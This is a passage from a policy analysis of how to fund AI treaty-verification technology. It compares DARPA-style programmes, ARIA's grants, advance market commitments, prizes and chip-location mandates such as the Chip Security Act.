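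They would also give the field some protection against losing a funder. The Paris Peace Forum found that AI safety research depends on a small number of funders and that nobody is ready to replace one that withdraws. A research fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX committed about $30 million to AI safety projects in nine months, and the recipients suddenly lost their support when FTX collapsed in 2022. Whoever pays for the first inspection team should set aside enough money for it to write up its work, and find out early whether a government or another philanthropist would take over the funding.

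## Would a DARPA-style programme spend the money better than ordinary grants?

Ordinary research grants usually go to the proposals that a panel of reviewers ranks highest, and the recipients then follow their own plans until the money runs out. DARPA, the American defence research agency, instead puts a programme manager in charge, typically for three to five years. The manager chooses a technical problem, sets a measurable goal and pays several teams to try different approaches. If a team misses its milestones, the manager can end its funding early and give the money to another team.

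A DARPA-style programme could help with additionality because a manager who notices that a company has started doing the same work can stop funding it, whereas a three-year university grant would normally continue. But the programme then depends heavily on the manager's judgement.

### When the model should work

In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2019) describe when they expect the DARPA model to do well. The funder should have a practical problem to solve, not just a field to advance. The technology should be young, with plenty of room to improve. Something should also be stopping good ideas from progressing on their own, such as a lack of collaboration between specialists. They also consider it essential that managers have the authority to design programmes and to choose and change projects.

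AI verification clearly has a mission, but only some of the work meets the other conditions.

| Work | Fit with the model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Seals and sensors that withstand a hostile state | Good | Young technology that needs several kinds of specialist |
| Network taps and recomputation | Good | The first pilots exist, but much remains to be improved |
| Faster proofs that a given model gave an answer | Poor | Companies are already improving them quickly |
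| Cameras for data centres | Poor | The technology is mature, so an ordinary contract would do |
| Practice inspections | Partial | Access and procedure matter more than new technology |

Early termination is most valuable when a cheap test can predict which projects will succeed. Suppose a new seal costs £5 million to develop, including £1 million for a prototype, and each design has a 20% chance of working. A funder with £10 million could pay for two complete projects, which gives a 36% chance that at least one works. Or it could pay six teams to build prototypes and then finish only the best design. If the prototypes always show which designs will work, the chance of success is about 74%. If they never do, it is 20%, because the funder is choosing a design at random. Funding six prototypes is better than funding two complete projects if the prototypes are informative at least 30% of the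 time.

Six teams of three engineers would need 18 people, which is more than Milton's estimate for the whole field. A verification programme might have to start with two or three teams, or recruit people from chip security and give them time to learn.

### SIEVE

DARPA has already run a programme on one of the tools, zero-knowledge proofs. It announced SIEVE (Securing Information for Encrypted Verification and Evaluation) in July 2019, when these proofs were mostly useful for cryptocurrencies. According to DARPA (2019), the proofs were designed to be easy to send and check, and did not necessarily scale to more complex statements. That design suited blockchains, where the statements, such as "this payment is valid", are fairly simple.

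The defence department wanted to prove much more complicated statements about its systems while keeping the details secret. DARPA's *SIEVE* sets a target of statements with billions of gates (the elementary logical steps of a computation), including statements about computations that could branch unpredictably. The department also wanted more efficient proofs that would remain secure against quantum computers.

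*DARPA asks Stealth Software to help advance trusted computing and cryptography*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports a $12.6 million contract for the research company Galois in April 2020 and $8.5 million for the first phase of Stealth Software's work. The total, about $21 million, is a rough lower bound on what DARPA planned to spend. ExecutiveBiz puts the four-year Galois contract at $12.8 million and adds that DARPA received 13 offers and committed only $2.7 million to Galois at the start. Governments often pay in instalments for budgetary reasons, but this also left DARPA free to stop before spending the other four-fifths.

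Galois measured its progress by how long it took to prove that a piece of software had a known flaw, without revealing the flaw. The figures below come from Galois' *Advancing the State of the Art in Zero Knowledge Proofs* and *SIEVE*.

| Software | Earlier proving time | Time in March 2024 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT | 17 minutes (October 2020) | 1 minute 33 seconds | 11 times |
| FFmpeg | 1 hour 47 minutes (April 2021) | 10 minutes 29 seconds | 10 times |
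| OpenSSL | 2 days 23 hours (April 2022) | 7 hours 45 minutes | 9 times |

Each of these results is an improvement of about one order of magnitude, less than the "orders of magnitude" a Galois engineer describes. Proving times halved roughly every seven to twelve months, which is impressive but slower than the four to six months suggested by the 2024 and 2026 results for language models. The tasks are too different for a fair comparison, and the SIEVE figures come from a contractor describing its own work.

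SIEVE did pay for work that blockchain investors had little reason to fund. Galois and General Electric showed how to prove properties of a hardware design without disclosing it. Galois also worked with the Estonian company Cybernetica to build a tool that let drivers prove they had met the conditions of an electric car subsidy without handing over their travel history. The subsidy required them to drive at least 80,000 kilometres in four years, at least 80% of it in Estonia.

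The Estonian tool can prove that a travel log meets the rule, but somebody still has to ensure that the log is accurate. A proof about a data centre's records would have the same weakness, so the verifier would still need taps or sensors to check them.

Private investment in zero-knowledge proofs began before SIEVE, and some of it later went to similar work. Succinct's SP1, for example, can prove that an ordinary program ran correctly, though it doesn't hide the data by default. SIEVE's clearest addition was therefore proofs of complex statements that also keep the data hidden. Galois' *Project Fromager* (2020) describes a lack of such proofs at the start of the programme, although Galois had just won a contract to develop them.

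SIEVE was well ahead of private investment in proofs about AI. Attestable announced its $20 million funding round seven years after SIEVE's launch and more than two years after Galois's contract ended. That would have given companies time to build on SIEVE's results, but the dates alone don't show that they did. An evaluator could check which of today's proof systems use methods that SIEVE funded or were built by people it funded.

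### How much should a funder specify?

DARPA told the SIEVE teams what kinds of statement to prove and let them choose the methods. A funder could instead specify the product or ask companies for ideas. The US Air Force has tried both within SBIR, the American small-business research programme. In 2018 it began holding open competitions, in which companies suggested technologies the Air Force might want, alongside conventional ones, in which it specified what it wanted.

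In *Opening Up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2021) applied the near-cut-off comparison from Howell's energy study to each type of competition separately. An open award raised a company's chance of attracting venture capital within two years by about five percentage points, and its chance of winning a defence contract outside the small-business programme by seven or eight. Conventional awards did not measurably improve either outcome, and mainly made companies more likely to win further small-business awards.

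The open awards were also cheaper, at about $50,000 for the first stage compared with about $150,000 for a conventional award. Raising the chance of venture funding by five percentage points means one extra venture-backed company for every 20 awards. That is about $1 million per extra company, compared with $1.7 million in Howell's study of energy grants. The $1 million excludes the larger awards that some companies received later.

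Open competitions attracted younger companies with less experience of defence work, which could explain some of the difference. Howell and colleagues present evidence that openness itself also mattered. A company usually knows more than the Air Force about what its technology could do, and an open call lets it propose something with both military and civilian customers.

This only tests one part of the DARPA model, since SBIR awards are small and their managers have less control. It is also hard to apply to a product that only a treaty inspector would buy. If a verification funder asked for good ideas, it might receive many proposals for features that companies already want to sell to banks. The funder might do better to specify the test but not the design. For example, it could ask for any method that reveals whether someone opened a server during the past six months, and let applicants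 propose seals, sensors or something else.

### What Scaling Trust pays for

ARIA is Britain's closest equivalent to DARPA. Its £49.8 million Scaling Trust programme has three tracks and aims to help AI agents, which can act on a person's behalf, deal safely with other agents they have no reason to trust.

| Track | Who receives the money | Planned amount |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Winners of open competitions | £8 million initial prize pool |
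| Tooling | Four to six teams building open-source agents and components | £200,000 to £2 million each |
| Fundamental research | Three research centres and 4 to 12 smaller teams | About £2–3 million per centre; typically £100,000–£300,000 per smaller project |

In the Arena, each agent gets a task and a set of security rules, such as keeping certain data private. It interacts with other agents and earns a score for both completing the task and obeying the rules. Some contestants enter only as attackers, who try to make other agents break their rules. ARIA planned to open the Arena by the last quarter of 2026, with £250,000 in prizes each quarter and a £1 million grand prize each season. Winners must publish their agents to collect the money. With four seasons a year, the initial £8 million would last about 19 months.

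ARIA argues that no AI company could run a neutral testing ground like this. That seems right, since competitors would suspect an AI company of favouring its own agents. ARIA also leaves the work of making agents more capable and better aligned with their users to industry, which already spends heavily on both. These are sensible ways to avoid displacing private money.

The part of ARIA's programme closest to treaty verification is research on physical security, including tamper-resistant sensors and ways to show that a sensor reading is genuine. ARIA plans one £2–3 million centre for this, about 4% to 6% of the programme's budget, and may add smaller projects. The programme's total of nearly £50 million therefore doesn't mean that other funders can treat verification as already covered.

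ARIA requires its programmes to be "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention", but it will be difficult to check afterwards whether they met this condition. ARIA chooses projects partly for how well they fit together, so there may be no clear cut-off for a comparison like Howell's. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notes that applicants need no match funding, so ARIA also learns less about whether anyone else would have paid.

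ARIA manages projects more gently than DARPA is usually said to. It plans to discuss milestones every quarter and says it would normally close a project by shared decision. That may encourage researchers to admit problems, but it could also make weak projects harder to stop.

### An £18 million award that ARIA cancelled

ARIA was more decisive with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme on mathematical methods for making AI and other critical systems safer. It had planned to give £18 million to a non-profit to develop machine-learning capabilities for the programme. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it had already offered up to five teams three and a half months of funding to prepare full proposals.

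ARIA then cancelled the award shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple, who was running the programme, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the capabilities he wanted would probably arrive soon "by default". He had been discussing the likelihood that no applicant would succeed when ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

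This is a good example of a manager using discretion to avoid deadweight. The teams had spent months preparing for an award that no longer existed, but the cost of that work was probably much smaller than £18 million. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* that ARIA moved the money into open-source tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She says the programme also changed because international agreement on its original approach had become less likely.

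### The £20 million call and the $70 million start-up

In May 2026 ARIA opened a £20 million call for teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs. This field, formal verification, uses mathematics to show that a program satisfies a written specification, and the work has been extremely laborious. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) cites seL4, a small operating-system component whose 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years to verify, or roughly 340 lines per person per year.

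AI can now do much of the search for a proof, and a small, trusted program can check the proof regardless of its source. ARIA planned to fund three to six teams of builders at about £2.5–3.5 million each, plus a separate team of attackers for £2–3 million. The builders would work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and prove a component, one for the attackers to try to break it, and one to review the results and choose the next target. ARIA's call names the software that runs AI models as one possible target, with goals such as protecting model weights and customers' data.

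On 29 October, the start-up &Truth announced $70 million (about £54 million) of seed funding for tools that check code and produce proofs others can inspect. This is nearly three times the size of ARIA's call. Kim (2026), in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*, reports that the company says the money came from leaders in AI safety and venture capital but doesn't name them. The company claims enormous gains in speed but hasn't published benchmark results.

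ARIA's call didn't stop investors from funding the field, though nobody knows whether they would have invested more without it. &Truth was founded earlier in 2026, so the call can't have led to its creation. The Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 and could have encouraged the founders or investors, but there is no public evidence that it did.

Some of ARIA's grants are more likely than others to be redundant now. The £20 million call excludes projects that only build tools. It pays for finished components, independent attacks and published specifications, which a tool company might not provide. The £18 million that ARIA moved into open-source proof tools seems to overlap more with &Truth's work, since &Truth also plans to open-source its basic libraries. The overlap is only partial, because ARIA's tools are meant to cover physical systems and uncertainty as well as software. Still, ARIA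 could reasonably review its software-proof work first, using the test that led it to cancel the machine-learning award.

Private money could also make ARIA's grants buy less. Each building team would have about two to four people, so the call might employ 6 to 24 specialists, some of whom &Truth may also want to hire. If this competition raises salaries, ARIA could spend the full £20 million and get fewer verified components.

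ARIA has some room to adjust because it now reviews new applications in quarterly batches, may make no awards in a given round, and can pause or close the call. It could ask applicants whether investors have offered to fund the same work, then track what rejected applicants do over the next year. That would be more informative than the size of &Truth's funding round.

### Correct software and honest operators

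Formal verification is different from AI verification. Under the inference rule, which bans training on certain chips, a formal proof might show that a particular program can't change a model's weights, but it wouldn't show that every chip was running that program or that the operator had no other chips.

A program can also be proved correct and still be unsafe if the specification omits one way of changing the weights. Such proofs also depend on assumptions about the system the program runs on. Anthropic and the company Theorem recently verified security properties at 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries, but the results relied on a model of how Linux behaves. They also covered only single-threaded programs for one type of processor, whereas a large AI cluster has thousands of chips working at once.

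ARIA's call leaves out several methods that a hostile state might use, including physical side channels and supply-chain tampering. Ammann also raises the problem of how an outsider can know that a proof applies to the system actually in use. Attestation could help if the verifier trusts the chip.

Formal verification would still be useful for the inspectors' own equipment. A network tap or seal controller could run a fairly small program, and each side could check the proof independently. If both sides trusted the hardware, the inspected state could then more easily accept that the tap doesn't copy its secrets. A funder should count this as a useful component, not as progress on detecting undeclared training.

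### The missing military buyer

The most serious objection to copying DARPA is that AI verification has no inspectorate with a procurement budget. DARPA has a potential customer in the same government, since the armed forces may buy the result if a defence project works, and their needs can shape the goal from the start. The manager of a verification programme might produce an excellent network tap that nobody installs, and would have little way of knowing beforehand which features a real inspector would require.

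A military customer doesn't guarantee adoption either. DARPA's HACMS programme used formal methods to protect vehicle control systems, which withstood skilled attackers in tests that included a manned helicopter. Dalrymple said DARPA had proved this a decade earlier, yet in 2026 ARIA still considered formal verification too slow and expensive for widespread use. Galois highlights three applications from SIEVE, concerning software flaws, hardware design and Estonian car subsidies, but doesn't mention the armed forces adopting any of them.

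HACMS and SIEVE both produced convincing demonstrations, and a verification programme could probably do the same. Demonstrations matter more in AI verification than in most fields, because governments may want to see that verification is feasible before they negotiate. The lack of a buyer is therefore a stronger objection to funding large-scale production than to funding prototypes and tests.

For the prototype stage, a funder could appoint a team of experienced inspectors and data-centre operators to act as the customer. They could write the requirements, try each device and have the power to reject it. The six practice inspections costed earlier would give the competing teams a realistic test for about £1.5 million, or 15% of a £10 million programme. The inspectors should come from outside the competing teams and have no stake in their companies. If they rejected every device, the manager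 would have good reason to stop before paying for a second version.

The model's short timescale is harder to fix. A DARPA manager leaves after a few years, but more than 25 years passed between Project Vela's development of monitoring and a comprehensive test ban. Before the manager leaves, somebody else has to agree to keep the designs and test results usable, and the programme's budget should include money for that.

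## When do purchase commitments, prizes and mandates work better than grants?

A panel of inspectors can tell engineers what a network tap should do, but a company still needs a reason to manufacture one. The grants discussed so far are push funding, which pays for research in advance. Pull funding, such as a purchase commitment or a prize, pays only for a result or a delivered product. A mandate is a law that requires companies to do the work, usually at their own expense.

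### Promising to buy something that doesn't exist yet

In an advance market commitment, a buyer binds itself to pay a set price for a product that does not yet exist, provided the product passes agreed tests. Without such a promise, once a company has spent its development budget, a buyer with no competitors can push the price down towards the cost of making each unit. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and a company that expects it may never start development. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, present the commitment as a way to reassure the company before it invests. Makers of verification equipment look especially exposed to hold-up, since their only buyers might be two governments or a single inspectorate.

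A company that can bear the risk should invest if:

**chance of success × (price − unit cost) × quantity > development cost**

In an invented example, a company is deciding whether to develop a tamper-evident enclosure for a rack of AI chips. Development and testing would cost £6 million, the design has a 40% chance of passing the tests, and each enclosure would cost £2,000 to make. At a price of £5,000, each sale would earn £3,000 over the manufacturing cost, or an expected £1,200 given the 40% chance of success. The company would therefore need an order of 5,000 enclosures to break even, so the smallest commitment that could persuade it to invest is about £25 million. A commitment of half that size would not persuade it to invest, whereas half a grant might at least pay for a prototype.

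This assumes the company trusts the buyer. If it doesn't, the left side of the formula has to include the chance that the buyer will pay. The buyer can compensate by ordering more enclosures or offering a higher price for each. The table assumes that a buyer who backs out does so before production starts.

| Chance that the buyer pays | Commitment at £5,000 each | Commitment for 5,000 enclosures at a higher price |
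|---|---|---|
| 100% | £25 million (5,000 enclosures) | £25 million (£5,000 each) |
| 80% | £31 million (6,250) | £29 million (£5,750) |
| 50% | £50 million (10,000) | £40 million (£8,000) |
| 25% | £100 million (20,000) | £70 million (£14,000) |

A government might offer to buy the enclosures only if it signs a treaty. If the company puts the chance of the government signing at 10%, the commitment for 5,000 enclosures has to reach £160 million. A philanthropist could remove most of the doubt by placing £25 million in escrow, but couldn't use the money for anything else while the engineers worked.

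A commitment isn't necessarily cheaper than a grant. If the supplier has no doubt it will be paid, the buyer in the example has a 40% chance of paying £25 million, an expected cost of £10 million. The buyer could instead fund the £6 million development itself and, if the design worked, buy 5,000 enclosures at cost for another £10 million. Its expected cost would be the same, £6 million plus 40% of £10 million.

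A commitment works better than a grant when the company knows more than the funder about its chance of success. A company that privately rates its chance at 10% would accept a grant, but it would expect to earn only £1.5 million from the commitment, so it would decline the commitment. However, a commitment requires the company to find the development money. If it spends the £6 million at the start, waits four years for payment and needs a 10% annual return, the smallest commitment that would attract it rises to about £37 million. A start-up may be unable to wait, however large the commitment. Kremer and colleagues see pull funding as a supplement to direct research grants.

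Paying for results also doesn't guarantee additionality. If a company was already going to develop the enclosure to protect AI developers' model weights, the commitment would give it an unnecessary £15 million margin. A grant would have wasted at most £6 million, the cost of development. The buyer can reduce this risk by paying only if the enclosure includes the treaty features that the company would otherwise leave out.

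### The pneumococcal vaccine

The pilot for this idea was a commitment to buy vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that the World Health Organization estimated was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007, and Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, launched the scheme in 2009. Kremer, Levin and Snyder belonged to the expert group that helped design it, so they know the details well but aren't neutral judges.

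Companies competed for ten-year contracts to supply vaccine at no more than $3.50 a dose. The planners expected poor countries to need 200 million doses a year. A company that promised 30 million doses a year, or 15% of that need, secured 15% of the fund ($225 million), which it received as a top-up on its early sales. The designers linked the money to capacity because, if the fund had only paid a subsidy on each dose, a company with no competitors could have built a small factory and collected the whole $1.5 billion slowly.

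GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year in 2010 and expanded later. By 2016 annual deliveries exceeded 160 million doses, enough for more than 50 million children, and 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccine. By 2018 nearly half of the children in the eligible countries were getting the full course, a higher share than in the rest of the world. A third supplier, the Serum Institute of India, qualified in 2019 and reportedly offered its vaccine at $2 a dose. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccines saved 700,000 lives.

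The commitment's effect on this supply is disputed. A vaccine for the strains common in rich countries already existed when the donors made their pledge, and vaccines for the strains in poor countries were in late-stage trials. The commitment therefore did little to spur their invention, though it may have led the companies to build more capacity sooner. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that "we lack a valid counterfactual", because nobody knows when the vaccines would have arrived, or at what price, without the commitment.

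Kremer and colleagues' best evidence is a comparison with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without a commitment. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine, and shortages were less severe. They estimate that 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine if it had spread as slowly as the rotavirus one. But this estimate rests on a single comparison, and the two vaccines may have spread at different speeds for other reasons. Kremer and colleagues explain why the other five vaccines they considered were worse matches, so the choice of rotavirus is reasonable, but the estimate is still imprecise. Outside reviewers of the paper, writing in The Unjournal's *Unjournal Evals*, also called for further checks on its estimates.

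Critics also objected that $3.50 was more than the vaccine cost to make. Kremer and colleagues reply that a company may refuse a price above its manufacturing cost, for example because it fears that richer countries will demand the same discount. They calculate that offering $3.50 was better than offering $2 if there was even a 4% risk that the companies would refuse the lower price, although the 4% figure depends on what else the savings could buy. They accept that at least one company would probably have taken less than $3.50, since both stayed when the price fell to $2.90. On 160 million doses a year, that 60-cent difference comes to $96 million.

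The vaccine makers could also sell in rich countries, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was paying $137 a dose in 2019. That market helped pay for the research, so the commitment mainly had to make supplying poor countries worthwhile. The maker of a treaty seal or enclosure would lack such a market, so a commitment would have to cover almost all of the development cost. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, find that the best design differs markedly with the product's stage of development. A verification funder therefore shouldn't simply copy the vaccine contract.

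The sponsors also wanted several suppliers, to keep prices low and avoid interruptions. Rival states might want several suppliers even more, since each state could insist on a device from a company it trusts. In the enclosure example, suppose two companies each have an independent 40% chance of success and will split the order if both succeed. Each company then needs the total order to be 6,250 enclosures instead of 5,000, which raises the commitment to about £31 million. The chance of getting at least one working design rises from 40% to 64%, but the buyer's expected bill doubles to £20 million.

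### Britain's £150 million for AI chips

The British government has adopted the same idea for AI hardware. DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), published in June, sets aside £150 million for an advance commitment to buy new kinds of inference chip, up from an earlier £100 million. The chips will go into a £750 million public supercomputer, and another £250 million will buy more specialised chips later. In July, DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice to organisations that might host the machine, still gave summer as the date for awarding the £150 million. The department doesn't appear to have announced a winner by early December. It expects the first chips to be running in early 2028.

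Private investors are already funding this kind of chip. Fractile, one of the British companies the plan highlights, raised £165 million in May 2026. In November it raised more than £500 million at a valuation of over £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*. OLIX, another of those companies, announced nine-figure funding in July, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*. Fractile's November round alone was more than three times the government's commitment.

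The £150 million is therefore unlikely to determine whether anyone builds such chips. It could still have helped indirectly, because a first customer reassures investors and the government had announced the £100 million version before Fractile's 2026 rounds. State funds also invested in both the Fractile and OLIX rounds, so the totals include some public money. An evaluator could ask the investors whether the commitment affected their decisions, preferably before the government names the winners.

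Attaching a verification requirement to these purchases might add more than the purchases themselves. DSIT's plan gives government customers a role in "setting expectations for performance and security" in the systems they buy. The department could require suppliers to:

- provide attestation in a format that outsiders can check;
- let independent engineers examine the firmware;
- leave room for network taps between servers;
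- report how well the chip can train a model as well as run one.

The last item would be cheap and relevant to the inference rule. A chip that is very slow at training would make cheating harder but not impossible, because some modern training methods spend much of their time on inference while the model generates practice answers. The supplier's figures would show how much protection the chip's design offers.

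It is probably too late to change the £150 million purchase, but the £250 million one is for hardware due in 2029–30. If the requirements raised its price by 2%, they would cost £5 million, at least a third of what Milton thinks the world has spent on verification research for international agreements. Most of that £5 million would be additional if suppliers had no other customer for the features. But a start-up struggling to finish its first chip might drop out of the bidding, so DSIT might do better to score these features as a bonus than to make all of them compulsory.

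DSIT could also use its choice of host site to secure access for people practising inspections. Its published considerations cover power, cooling, cybersecurity certificates and experience with novel hardware, but not this access. Adding a few weeks of it a year would cost little if DSIT did so before choosing the host.

The £180 million Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Programme might suit the taps and seals better. It pays small companies to solve problems that public bodies have described, and it awarded its first two contracts on 2 December (Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, 2026). The AI Security Institute could propose a verification problem. But companies in the scheme keep their intellectual property, so the contract would also have to guarantee that foreign inspectors could examine the design.

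### Prizes and open competitions

Like a purchase commitment, a prize pays out only if development succeeds, but the funder gets a working design without buying any units. For the same enclosure, a company with a 40% chance of winning a £15 million prize would, on average, just cover its £6 million development cost. If more companies enter, each has a smaller chance of winning, and the prize may no longer be large enough to attract them.

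Good evidence on prizes is scarce because sponsors tend to choose fields that are already exciting, which makes the effect of the prize hard to isolate. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012) addresses this problem by studying a century of competitions held by the Royal Agricultural Society of England from 1839. For part of that time, the society rotated its prizes among types of farm equipment on a fixed schedule, so it couldn't just pick popular fields. The prizes attracted many more entries and improved the quality of patents in the chosen fields. Medals had a larger effect than money, perhaps because a medal helped a manufacturer sell its machines to farmers. A winning treaty seal would have no comparable customers, so its inventor might care much more about the cash.

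An open competition can achieve a lot without prize money, as the US standards agency, NIST, has shown. In 2016 it invited cryptographers to submit encryption and signature methods that could withstand a quantum computer. It accepted 69 submissions into the first round, published them for anyone to attack, and issued the first three standards in August 2024. The reward for winning was adoption, since federal agencies have to use NIST's standards and many companies follow them.

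The attacks were as valuable as the designs. In 2022 two researchers broke a candidate called SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core, although it had survived several rounds of review. Many of the contestants worked at universities or large technology companies and would have studied the subject anyway, but NIST got them to attack one another's work and settle on common methods. A funder can get such behavioural additionality for little more than the cost of running the contest.

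Physical seals are harder to test in an open contest than software is. Anyone could download SIKE, and the contestants in ARIA's Arena are also software. A contest for seals would have to pay its attackers in advance, which would make it more like an ordinary research programme.

Prizes and purchase commitments also need a written test. NIST could define a broken encryption method quite precisely. No treaty body has written a specification for an AI enclosure, so nobody can say how long it should resist attack, how much false alarms matter or who may open it for repairs. If a funder guesses these requirements wrongly, it could owe £25 million for 5,000 enclosures that no inspector will use. Companies would also lobby for a specification that only their own product meets, a problem Kremer and colleagues expect with products close to market.

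The vaccine scheme required each country to contribute to the cost, which gave it some protection because a country won't usually pay for something it doesn't want. A verification funder could similarly pay only if two governments each test an enclosure and accept it. But if the company thinks each government has a 70% chance of accepting a working design, and their decisions are independent, the chance that both accept is only 49%. That puts the commitment close to the third row of the table above, at £40 million to £50 million. Paying two governments' engineers to agree on a test first would probably be a better use of the next £1 million.

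### Requiring chips to show where they are

The nearest thing to a verification mandate is the Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of checking the location of advanced chips sent abroad. By 4 December 2026, leaders of both houses and the last committee chairman whose approval they needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the measure was then likely to become law.

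One way to check a chip's location is to send it a message from a server at a known place and time how long it takes to reply with an attestation. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip from a server in Kuala Lumpur takes no more than four milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 600 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may have been busy.

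The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected to the requirements in March 2026, calling them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, recalls that Nvidia's representatives reacted in private discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

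Nvidia had by then built something similar. In December 2025 it presented Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips and can show which country the chips are in, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Customers install the software themselves. It uses signal delays to estimate location about as precisely as ordinary internet services do, according to Reuters, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US to use the software.

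It is uncertain how much of this the bill caused. Data-centre operators have their own reasons to track the health of thousands of expensive chips, so Nvidia might have written the software anyway. Making customers use it is more likely a response to political pressure, but the bill wasn't the only source of that pressure. American prosecutors were investigating one of Nvidia's customers in Singapore over alleged smuggling, and senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive about export controls three days after the announcement. The mandate would contribute most clearly by extending location checks to other chip-makers and keeping them in place after the scandal fades.

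A philanthropic grant to develop the same feature for Nvidia would now be almost pure deadweight. Before 2025, a small grant for an independent demonstration might have been much more useful, because the demonstration would have countered the industry's claim that the method was untested. Public research can also affect what a mandate requires. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 called for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the law takes effect, according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). If that wording survives, the first requirement will reward companies for using existing methods rather than inventing stronger ones.

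The most useful hardware for a treaty would therefore remain unbuilt. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, acknowledges that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware and says the hardware will need "significant additional R&D". Signal timing may be the cheapest option and may still deter a smuggler who would have to fake the location of thousands of chips, but a hostile state would be much harder to deter.

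The committee's version would also let the Commerce Department choose on-site audits instead of signals. Like the new state audit laws, this could give inspectors some paid work. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, points out that the text calls for "periodic" audits and doesn't clearly require surprise visits. An operator who knows the date of an audit can move the evidence beforehand. Commerce could require surprise visits when it writes the rules.

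Even a perfect location check would cover only part of the inference rule. It could help show that declared chips haven't moved to a hidden data centre, but not whether they are training a model. It would also apply only to chips sent abroad, so China couldn't use it to check data centres in the US. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to check its licence before operating. That could create a large commercial market for tamper-resistant hardware, which would make grants for the same hardware less additional. But the law would raise the same fear of a foreign off switch as the more ambitious FlexHEG, which would make the hardware a poor basis for an agreement between rivals.
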